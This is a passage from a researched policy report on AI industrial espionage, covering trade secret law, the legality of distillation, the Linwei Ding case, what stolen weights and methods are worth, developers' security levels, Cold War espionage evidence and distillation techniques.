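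In a civil lawsuit, the owner must also show that the other side obtained or used the secret wrongfully. "Improper means" include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, electronic espionage and breaking a duty of secrecy, but not reverse engineering or independent discovery. A company that uses a secret somebody else stole can also be liable if it knew or had reason to know about the theft. A Chinese developer therefore could not escape liability by buying stolen files from a middleman, though an American court might struggle to enforce a judgment against it.

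The two crimes differ mainly in who stands to benefit. The comparison below uses the U.S. Code's *§1831. Economic espionage* (2021) and the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage*. The penalties come from Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

| | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
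| Who stands to benefit | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, its agent, or an organisation it controls |
| What the thief must intend or know | That the theft will injure the owner | That the theft will benefit the foreign government, agent or organisation |
| Link to a product or service in commerce | Required | Not required |
| Maximum prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |
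| Maximum fine per count | $250,000 | $5 million |

An organisation counts as part of a foreign government's apparatus if that government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or dominates it. A private Chinese start-up does not meet this standard just by being Chinese. Someone who steals an American company's methods for such a start-up commits ordinary theft, unless prosecutors can prove that the thief intended to benefit the Chinese state.

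### How know-how leaves a company

Most of the ways in which one developer learns from another are legal:

| Channel | Example | Usual position under American law |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | DeepSeek's technical reports | Lawful |
| Open weights | Cursor building Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5 | Lawful within the terms of the licence |
| Inference from a rival's product | Developers releasing reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1 | Lawful |
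| Staff who change employer | An engineer who joins a competitor | Lawful to use skills, unlawful to use secrets |
| Paid access used against its terms | Training on a rival model's answers | Breach of contract, sometimes perhaps computer fraud |
| Copied files | Ding's uploads from Google's network | Theft of trade secrets |
| Network intrusion | A hacker reading a company's internal messages | Computer crime, and theft if the hacker takes secrets |

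Copying confidential files and breaking into networks are clearly industrial espionage. Hiring and paid access are harder to classify, because much depends on what the developer obtains and how.

The channels also reinforce each other. A developer may have read hundreds of papers without knowing which of their ideas still work in a very large model. It could learn which paper to take seriously from a single remark by someone who has seen a leading company's results. Almost all the useful technical detail would then come from a lawful source, and an outsider would struggle to tell that a secret had played any part.

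### Methods carried in memory

An engineer who leaves an American developer for a Chinese one could take trade secrets without taking any files. Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, facts that an employee has memorised can still be trade secrets, but the employee's personal skills, talents and abilities cannot. For example, the exact mix of sources in a training dataset is a fact, so it can be a trade secret even if the engineer only remembers it. The engineer is free to use skills anywhere, including a good sense of why a training run has become unstable.

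Knowledge of what failed lies somewhere in between. The engineer might warn new colleagues against a certain design because it helped in small models but not in large ones. That warning could save the new employer costly experiments, and it could meet all three conditions for a trade secret. But the colleagues may hear it as ordinary professional judgement, and the engineer may not remember whether the knowledge came from a confidential experiment, a published paper or a conversation at a conference.

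Such a case would be difficult to prove because a conversation, unlike copying files, usually leaves no record. The former employer would also have to show that its rival avoided the design because of the engineer, and not because it had tried the design itself. Deliberately passing on confidential results is industrial espionage in the sense used here, but simply working better because of past experience is not.

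### The legal status of distillation

A company can also buy a rival model's answers in bulk and train its own model on them, which is called distillation. Many people in Washington describe this as theft. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill on 22 April 2026, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, that would require the government to assess such campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them. The White House issued a memorandum on the subject the next day.

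Existing law gives this description little support. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) finds that none of the main kinds of intellectual property fits distillation well. A distiller never sees the model's code and so cannot copy it, and copyright does not protect AI-generated answers without enough human authorship. Training on answers doesn't in itself use a patented method. Trade secret law requires secrecy, but any paying customer can obtain ordinary answers.

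The first of two counterarguments on trade secrets is that a large collection of answers may be secret even if each answer is public. In *Compulife v. Newman*, a federal appeals court let a trade secret claim proceed against a defendant who had allegedly collected enough life insurance quotes from a public website to make up a share of the owner's database large enough to threaten its business. Sokhansanj doubts that this would extend to distillation, because the case concerned a proprietary database and allegedly copied code. No AI company has compiled a database of all the answers its model could give.

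The other argument is that the secret is what the model has learned. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* describes a developer that spends billions of dollars creating a model's internal representations, then deliberately offers access to the model without releasing them. The argument's weak point is that the distiller doesn't obtain those representations either. It observes the model's behaviour and trains another model to behave similarly, which resembles lawful reverse engineering. Using false accounts would make the access improper, since improper means include misrepresentation, but the model's public answers still wouldn't be secrets.

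The claim would be stronger if a distiller extracted something the developer hides from all its customers, such as a model's full private reasoning. Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that there was no evidence of this. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of extracting its model's chain-of-thought processes. Both accounts can be true if the Chinese developers got the model to write out new explanations of its reasoning but never saw the original reasoning. The article treats whether extracted answers can be trade secrets as a novel question.

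Breach of contract is a simpler claim. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* calls contract law "the real battleground", because most leading developers forbid large-scale extraction in their terms of service. But if copyright law leaves a model's answers free for anyone to use, a court might not let a company restrict that use through its standard terms.

Computer fraud law may offer the best route to a criminal case. Since the Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021, breaking a website's terms has generally not been enough for a conviction under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Evading a block is more serious. In *United States v. Cuomo*, an appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website to reach protected records. A distiller that opens accounts under false names after the developer has banned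 it is doing something similar. *Just Security* also considers this law a potentially better fit than trade secret law, but notes that the United States could hardly enforce indictments against people in China.

After US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation in September 2026, the Chinese commerce ministry responded that the allegations had no legal basis and that developers everywhere, including American ones, use the technique (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry is right that the technique is common in both countries. Elon Musk has testified in court that his company xAI distilled OpenAI's models to some extent. But the American accusations also concern false accounts and evaded bans, which the ministry's response does not address.

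Distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another developer's model, is best treated separately from the theft of files. A company that buys the answers under its own name breaks a contract but steals no secret. Using false accounts comes closer to industrial espionage because the company gains access by deception, but most of what it receives is still information that the developer sells to everyone.

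### The Linwei Ding case

Ding joined Google in May 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

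The files described the design of Google's custom AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and of its GPU systems. They also covered the software that lets these chips exchange data and the software that coordinates thousands of them as one supercomputer. Another part described the SmartNIC, a network card that speeds up communication inside Google's data centres. The Justice Department's description of the secrets does not include model weights or methods for training a better model.

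Ding planned to use the material in China. Around June 2022 he was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. By early 2023 he was founding his own company, Zhisuan, and acting as its chief executive. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023 he also applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, writing that he planned to help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure.

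Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of theft of trade secrets. In February 2025 they expanded the case to seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, according to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. Ding asked the court to dismiss the espionage charges, arguing that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria refused, ruling that the law does not require sponsorship, PYMNTS reported. Prosecutors would still have to prove that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government.

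At the 11-day trial, the two sides disagreed about how useful the documents were. The prosecution questioned a computer science professor from MIT and a foreign policy expert to show the documents' value to rivals and to China. A technical expert for the defence said that nobody could replicate Google's technology from them and that they had minimal value to competitors, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Ding's lawyer argued in closing that his client "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts. The Justice Department called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

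On 29 June 2026, Judge Chhabria refused to acquit Ding of theft or give him a new trial, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August, Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts, leaving only the theft convictions.

One problem for prosecutors was that Ding had uploaded the files by April 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from that September and later. They tried to link the two through his December download, but Chhabria had already expressed doubts about this at a hearing, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*. In his ruling, he found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding meant to give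 it the secrets. By late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Chhabria also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller (2026), *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The prison term is far below the ten-year maximum for a single count of theft. By October Ding was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

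The State Department nevertheless sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese entities on 19 October. The other four are the start-up investor MiraclePlus, two of its funds and a partnership that one of those funds owns. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) says the sanctions bar Americans from buying significant equity or debt in them. The law behind the sanctions covers those who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. It does not require a conviction for economic espionage, so Chhabria's August ruling did not prevent the sanctions.

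The case proves that an insider took valuable files with a Chinese business in mind, but not that the Chinese state directed him or that anyone in China used the files. There is no public evidence that Zhisuan built its supercomputer or that any Chinese developer trained a better model with Google's secrets.

The files would also have been an odd way to offset missing compute. Better chip designs add compute and better networking gets more work out of each chip, but neither reduces the FLOP needed to reach a given capability. A Chinese company with Google's chip designs would still need a factory able to make the chips and enough high-bandwidth memory for them.

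### Other cases at AI companies

In July 2024 *The New York Times* reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from an employee discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives told employees in April 2023 but did not disclose the breach publicly, in part because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. The breach has no proven link to China, and no public evidence shows that the information reached a Chinese developer.

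American companies also accuse people who leave for domestic rivals of taking confidential information. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI. xAI did not allege that a Chinese developer had benefited, but the case illustrates how easily such information can move between companies when people with access to it are in demand.

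Proving that a theft served the Chinese state has been difficult outside AI as well. The United States first used the Economic Espionage Act against a Chinese state-owned company when it charged the Pangang group over secrets for making a white pigment. The trial began on 7 July 2026, after more than a decade of litigation. A week later the government dropped the case for good without explaining why, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. The state's ownership of Pangang was not in doubt, but in an AI case involving a private start-up, prosecutors would also have to establish the link to the state.

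### Theft of chip-making secrets

Chipmaking secrets belong in a different category because they help increase the supply of compute rather than offset a lack of it. If a Chinese factory learns to produce more or better chips, the Chinese developers that buy them have more compute.

The theft of secrets from Micron, an American maker of memory chips, is a well-documented example. The Taiwanese chipmaker UMC had agreed to develop memory technology for Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-owned company. UMC hired engineers from Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary, who brought confidential Micron files and used them in their work. In October 2020 UMC pleaded guilty in an American court to trade secret theft and agreed to pay a $60 million fine.

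A federal judge acquitted Fujian Jinhua, the Chinese state-owned company, in February 2024 after a trial without a jury. UMC's guilty plea therefore establishes that the theft happened during a project for Fujian Jinhua, but not that Fujian Jinhua itself committed a crime.

Jinhua was developing DRAM, the type of memory that manufacturers stack to make high-bandwidth memory. DRAM trade secrets could eventually ease the shortage of high-bandwidth memory that limits Huawei's output of AI chips. But making high-bandwidth memory takes more manufacturing steps than making ordinary DRAM, and the United States restricted Jinhua's access to American equipment in October 2018. There is no public evidence that Micron's secrets improved a Chinese AI model, even indirectly.

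### Why successful theft might stay hidden

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft for a long time. According to the 2024 indictment, Ding pasted material from Google's files into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded the PDFs. This helped him avoid immediate detection, and he kept uploading files for about a year.

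A company that discovers a theft may prefer to keep it quiet, because disclosure can alarm customers and investors and may reveal the company's weaknesses to other attackers. The first public report of the OpenAI breach came more than a year after it happened. Intelligence agencies also have reasons to stay silent, since revealing what they know about a theft can expose how they found out.

The use of a stolen method is even harder to detect. A finished model contains no record of whether its developers discovered a technique themselves, read about it or took it from a competitor. AI developers often rediscover each other's methods independently, so a Chinese model that used the same unpublished method as an American one would be weak evidence of theft.

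Court cases probably also misrepresent the typical thief. Ding stored the files on his employer's cloud service and advertised his plans to investors. A professional intelligence service would be more careful, and people working for it in China would rarely be tried in the United States. The lack of public evidence that theft has improved a Chinese model is therefore only weak evidence that it hasn't.

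Chinese developers' publications provide a better check on at least some of their gains. For example, most of DeepSeek-V3's compute saving over Llama 3.1 405B came from mixture-of-experts, a published design, so theft isn't needed to explain it. Theft is harder to rule out for training data and post-training, because developers tend to reveal less about how they select examples, grade answers and combine the results into a finished model.

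## What stolen model weights and methods would be worth

A Chinese developer that stole an American model's weights would have a finished model immediately, but only that one. If it stole methods instead, it would still have to train its own models, but it would get more out of its compute in each one. The value of either depends on what the developer can do with it and how quickly it becomes outdated.

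### What each kind of secret saves

A thief who has a model's weights can skip both the training run and the research behind it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, focuses on weights for this reason. To use them, the thief needs only the network's design, which the weights may reveal, and enough compute to run the model.

Running a stolen model can still take a lot of compute. Training takes about three times as much compute per token as running the model, so running it has used as much compute as training did once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For DeepSeek-V3, that is 44 trillion tokens. A million people using 10,000 tokens a day each would take twelve years to reach that total, but a hundred million people would take only 44 days. Stolen weights would save nearly all the compute for a thief who used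 the model for research or intelligence work, and much less for a company serving the public.

A stolen method raises A, the efficiency factor in the formula for effective compute, but leaves the gap in physical compute unchanged. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a developer whose methods are six months behind the leader's could raise its effective compute about 3.2-fold by stealing everything the leader learned in that time. If it falls 2.7-fold a year, the estimate for pre-training alone, the gain would be 1.6-fold.

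*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), argues that some methods are nevertheless worth more than any single model, because a developer can use them in successive generations of models. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Anyone who had stolen the technique before it was published could have made all their later models more useful. The report adds that a training recipe is worth little to a thief without the compute, data and engineers to use it. For a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute, stolen weights would be worth more than methods at first, since no other single secret can make up for the whole compute gap.

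Training code contains working implementations of methods, including small settings that a paper might leave out. Stealing it could save months of engineering, but developers often write it for particular chips, as DeepSeek did with its scheduling software for the H800. Data works equally well on any hardware. If better data accounts for most recent efficiency gains, as Patel and Han's experiments suggest, a stolen dataset could be worth more than a stolen algorithm.

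| Secret | What the thief saves | What the thief still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The training run and research behind one model | Compute to run the model |
| Methods | Part of the compute for every later training run, and some experiments | Compute for training, data, and engineers who can make the methods work |
| Code | The same as methods, plus much of the engineering | Compute for training, data, and similar chips or time to adapt the code |
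| Data | The cost of producing it, and part of the compute for later training runs | Compute for training and a good training recipe |

### How quickly the value decays

Suppose a follower is seven months behind the leader and both improve at the same pace. If the follower steals the leader's best weights and can run them immediately, it has a model as good as the leader's. The leader then moves ahead again, while the follower's own models gradually catch up with the stolen one.

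| Months after the theft | Lag with the stolen weights | Lag without them | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |

After seven months the follower would have built an equally good model anyway. Over those seven months, the theft halves its average lag to three and a half months. The first months are the most valuable, so a follower that needed two months to get the stolen model running would lose about half of the total benefit.

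The benefit lasts longer if the stolen model speeds up the follower's research. If research goes 20 percent faster for those seven months, the follower does 8.4 months of work and ends up 5.6 months behind instead of seven. It keeps that 1.4-month gain even after the stolen model is out of date. The follower could also train the stolen model further, as Cursor did with the open-weight model Kimi K2.5.

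A continuing leak would be worth much more than a single theft. A follower that obtained new weights every three months would never be more than three months behind. A leak of methods could also have a lasting effect. If an insider cut the follower's delay in learning about the leader's improvements from six months to one, the follower's efficiency handicap would shrink from 3.2-fold to 1.2-fold at the tenfold yearly rate. This would be equivalent to having about 2.6 times as much compute for as long as the leak continued.

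Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect some methods to give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, depending on how soon someone else discovers the same method or a better one.

### How well companies protect their secrets

RAND's 2024 report defined five security levels according to the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, summarises them along these lines:

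| Level | Strongest attacker the developer can probably stop | Attacker's budget | Length of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Days |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Weeks |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Up to $1 million | Months |
| 4 | Foreign intelligence agencies in their standard operations | Up to $10 million | About a year |
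| 5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Up to $1 billion | Several years |

In 2024 RAND urged companies to keep weights on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people access to them and set up programmes against insider threats. It judged that companies could take most of its recommended steps within about a year but had not yet fully done so. It thought it was not yet feasible to protect an internet-connected model against the most capable states, and that the necessary measures might take five years to develop.

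Progress since then appears to have been modest. In April 2025 Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 and thought Google might be at level 3. That July, the policy paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) stated that no company met level 3. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported in December 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. If these ratings are right, the companies can stop most criminals but not a determined intelligence service.

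Anthropic's commitments are similar in scope. In May 2025 it introduced stronger protections against the theft of weights, described in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the policy behind them, which covers criminals, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, but not state hackers who specifically target Anthropic. The evaluation gave Anthropic 10 percent on one criterion because the policy lacked measurable thresholds for containing its models. Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, cites RAND's work in arguing that a company cannot achieve security against states without help from the national security community.

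Reaching Level 5 would take years of preparation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) begins with the slowest steps, such as building special facilities and buying secure hardware. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says companies have too little incentive to pay for this themselves because much of the benefit goes to the public. Running a finished model securely may be easier. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a design that companies could build with proven technology, but its limited connections and fixed software would make it unsuitable for most commercial services.

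Methods are harder to protect than weights. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so a company is more likely to notice if someone moves them. Dean assumes that the most important insights from a month of research fit into 10 kilobytes of text, and that about 1,000 employees at a leading American company have broad access to them. Many of those employees could reproduce the insights from memory.

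Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who consulted 20 experts, recommend dividing knowledge among employees so that few people know everything. At the highest of their five levels for protecting methods, researchers could work on the most sensitive ideas only at approved sites, where they might have to live, and would face travel restrictions. Such rules would slow research, which often depends on combining ideas from different teams, so a leader that adopted them could lose part of its lead.

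### The theft imagined in "AI 2027"

In the scenario AI 2027, which Dean's forecast supplements, China steals the weights of Agent-2, the best model of a fictional American company called OpenBrain, in early 2027. DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer in the scenario, is about six months behind OpenBrain when this happens. The US government finds out within a month and helps OpenBrain improve its security, but raising its security from level 3 to level 5 takes about a year.

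By the arithmetic above, stealing Agent-2 would put DeepCent at most six months ahead of its own work. The theft matters more in the scenario because AI models already do much of the research, so a better model speeds up work on the next one. This is an assumption about future models, so it doesn't show what past thefts were worth. Dean's estimate of continuing leaks is rough. He starts from the approximate share of spies among key Manhattan Project staff and assumes that between 0.5 and 1 percent of American employees with access to important secrets pass them on.

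### East Germany's returns from espionage

The best measurement of what espionage is worth to the thief comes from East Germany. Its secret police, the Stasi, gathered Western technology partly because Western countries restricted exports to the communist bloc. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) uses a Stasi database that survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. The database lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that informants supplied between 1968 and 1989. The paper uses the Stasi's keywords to match 151,627 of them to 16 industrial sectors. About two-thirds of the matched items concerned computers and electronics.

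For each sector they calculated total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. They then compared the information received over three years, relative to the sector's output, with the change in the productivity gap between West and East Germany over the next three years, controlling for patent applications, the initial gap, and lasting differences between sectors. An increase in information of one standard deviation, a measure of how much the inflow typically varied, narrowed the gap by 6.9 percentage points.

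Glitz and Meyersson considered whether their estimate might be too high because the Stasi spied hardest in sectors where it expected East Germany to catch up anyway. When they used changes in the flow of information that the Stasi was less likely to have planned, such as those caused by the loss of productive informants, the estimated benefit became larger. They also checked 18 other developed economies that did not receive the Stasi's information and found no clear link between that information and those economies' productivity gaps with West Germany.

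Glitz and Meyersson (2020), published in the *American Economic Review*, estimate that without espionage, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) expresses the same result as a gain of about 15 percent and puts the total return at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The paper's 2017 version implied a loss of only about 6 percent, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Both estimates are small compared with the productivity gap, since West German productivity was nearly three times East Germany's in 1989.

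Espionage also reduced East Germany's own research. According to the 2017 estimates, a one-standard-deviation increase in information lowered later patent applications by about half their average level. Without stolen technology, East Germany would have done more research of its own, which would have made up for about a quarter of the lost productivity.

Most of the benefit came from the 2.8 percent of assessed items that Stasi evaluators rated "very valuable". Sectors that were already close to West German technology gained the most. In the sectors furthest behind, espionage had no statistically clear effect, probably because engineers there were less able to use the stolen information.

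### Copying computers

Computers and electronics are the closest match to AI in the East German data. West German productivity in that sector was 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989. Glitz and Meyersson's 2017 simulation suggests the ratio would have reached 6.6 without espionage. By that estimate, the Stasi's largest espionage effort prevented most of the widening but did not close the gap.

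The Soviet Union's copying of IBM computers had a similar outcome. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies decided to build a family of computers compatible with IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. The first ones appeared in the early 1970s, after IBM had announced the next generation, the System/370. By 1970 East Germany had obtained and reverse-engineered more than a dozen Western computers, including the IBM 360. Its state company Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year by 1973.

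Copying kept the Soviet bloc behind in one sense, because engineers could copy a machine only after it existed. It is unclear whether they would have done better with their own designs, because Soviet factories struggled to make reliable components and compatible machines could at least run software written for IBM's. The Soviet Union often had trouble using what its spies obtained, and many acquisitions led to technical dead ends, according to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth?* (2017).

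### What carries over to AI

Leading Chinese developers are close to the American frontier, so they resemble the East German sectors that gained most from espionage. Stolen industrial technology is often hard to use without tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people seldom write down. This would be less of an obstacle for Chinese developers, because they already train large models and have engineers who could recognise a useful secret. Using stolen weights takes even less tacit knowledge, because a copy of a model performs exactly as well as the original, whereas a Soviet engineer with a stolen computer still had to build a factory to produce more of them.

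Espionage displaced research in East Germany, but it is uncertain whether it would do so in China. East German companies sent the Stasi lists of technology they wanted, and they faced little competition at home. Chinese AI developers compete with one another, and a company that relied only on stolen methods could fall behind rivals that also invented their own. DeepSeek and Moonshot's published work shows that they still do original research.

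More recent evidence on Chinese espionage mostly concerns the victims. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) examines 164 publicly known incidents involving American companies. China benefited from 80 percent of these incidents. After a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending fell by about 40 percent within five years, while failed attempts had no such effect. The paper found no evidence that China's share of world exports rose in the affected industries.

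Espionage could therefore narrow a gap by weakening the leader, even if the thief gains little. That seems unlikely in AI at present. The losses were largest in industries that spent relatively little on research, where a company could rely on the same technology for years. Leading AI companies spend billions of dollars a year replacing their technology.

The main difference from Cold War espionage is that AI secrets lose their value faster. In November 1986 the East German company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a 1-megabit memory chip, and informants delivered some of the technology between May and September 1988. If the compute needed for a given AI capability falls tenfold a year, it falls about 30-fold in the eighteen months between that request and the May delivery. An AI developer that waited that long for a stolen method would probably have found a better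 one by then.

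## What a developer gains by training on a rival model's outputs

Distillation lets a developer train its own model (the student) on the outputs of a rival's model (the teacher) without stealing the rival's weights. Of all the ways to save compute, it most plausibly favours the side with less. Estimates of the gain range from a modest head start in post-training to a several-fold saving in compute.

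### Learning from probabilities and learning from text

Toner (2026), who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, testified to the US Senate that Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition. When the original method is applied to language models, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives every possible next token. This requires more than the teacher's answers, which contain only the tokens that software drew using those probabilities.

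Suppose that at some point in a sentence the teacher gives "big" a probability of 0.7, "large" 0.2 and "huge" 0.1. Training adjusts the student to lower

loss = −[0.7 × log s(big) + 0.2 × log s(large) + 0.1 × log s(huge)]

where s is the student's own probability for each word. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, so the student can learn about all three words from one sentence.

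Paid services don't give customers all these probabilities. A customer who gets only the text sees a single draw, perhaps "big", and the loss becomes −log s(big). *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) proves that training on such draws pushes the student in the same direction on average, but with more noise. So the student needs more examples to learn the same thing. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes this text-only form as a way of making synthetic data.

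A developer that has the teacher's weights can still use the original form of distillation and save a lot of compute. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) describes three small students trained on the probabilities of an open model with 8 billion weights. Each student processed 1.7 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for the teacher. The student with 1.5 billion weights took about half as much compute as EuroLLM-1.7B and a seventh as much as SmolLM2-1.7B, two models of similar size trained without a teacher. The students' performance was competitive. These figures exclude the compute used to train the teacher, which was more than forty times what the 1.5-billion-weight student took.

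### What developers use a teacher for

The most common use is to collect worked solutions. The developer gathers questions, has the teacher answer them, throws out poor answers and trains the student to predict the remaining text token by token, a stage engineers call supervised fine-tuning. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open model Olmo 3 and writes the newsletter *Interconnects*, puts a typical dataset at around a million prompts. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he writes that good prompts are often the hardest part to get. Solutions that include the teacher's reasoning are more useful than answers alone, because the student can learn how to plan, check its work and abandon a bad approach.

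To train agents, developers collect records of the teacher model's tool use. Each record lists the files the teacher opened, the commands it ran, the errors that came back and what it did next. Web pages contain few such records, so a strong agent is a valuable source of them.

The teacher model can also grade the student's work, which is useful for the many tasks, such as writing a report, that have no single right answer a program could check. The developer can write a list of criteria and have the teacher score the student's attempts against it during reinforcement learning. The developer can also have the teacher pick the better of two answers, then train a separate grading model on those choices.

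Some uses of a rival model's outputs are so indirect that it is hard to say whether they count as distillation. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* gives the example of a developer that uses a GPT model to produce training data for a small program that turns PDFs into clean text. The developer then uses that program to convert a huge number of documents and trains a new language model on the resulting text. GPT contributed to the new model, but it would be hard to say how much.

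Newer methods have the student write an attempt and the teacher assign a probability to every token in it. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) calculates that such an update takes only slightly more compute than one in ordinary reinforcement learning. In a test with a 4-billion-weight student and an 8-billion-weight teacher, training steps soon became faster than in ordinary reinforcement learning, because the student learned the teacher's shorter way of reasoning. Because these methods require the teacher's probabilities for the student's text, they suit open-weight teachers and a developer's own models, such as the specialists that DeepSeek merged into V4, but not a rival's closed model.

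### Early imitations of ChatGPT

The first attempts to copy a leading chatbot looked more successful than they were. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers, mostly from conversations users had posted online. About 70 paid raters compared the imitations with ChatGPT on 255 prompts and judged roughly 70 percent of the imitations' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

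But on general knowledge, factual questions and programming, where answers can be checked, the imitation models scored no higher than before the training, and sometimes lower. They had copied ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its accuracy, and raters who didn't know the subject missed the errors.

Narrow imitation worked much better. Training a model on 6,000 synthetic examples of one type of factual question sharply raised its accuracy on such questions, nearly to ChatGPT's level. Starting from a larger model helped far more than adding imitation data. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that matching ChatGPT broadly would take either much more capable base models or an enormous and varied dataset. Leading Chinese developers now have strong base models and can collect billions of tokens of worked reasoning, so the 2023 result is a poor guide to what they can gain today.

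### Distilling DeepSeek-R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known modern experiment. DeepSeek used R1 to produce 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on them, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The table shows the fine-tuned Qwen models' percentage scores on a maths competition (AIME 2024), a broader maths test (MATH-500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming problems (LiveCodeBench).

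| Model | Active parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
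| GPT-4o, for comparison | undisclosed | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

Even the smallest student beat GPT-4o on both maths tests, but it was far behind on science and programming. The 14-billion-parameter student scored only about 3 points below its teacher on MATH-500, compared with 12 points below on the science questions. Skill at standard maths problems seems to fit into a small model more easily than broad scientific knowledge. The largest Qwen student has nearly as many active parameters as R1, so it saves little compute per token, although it needs far less memory.

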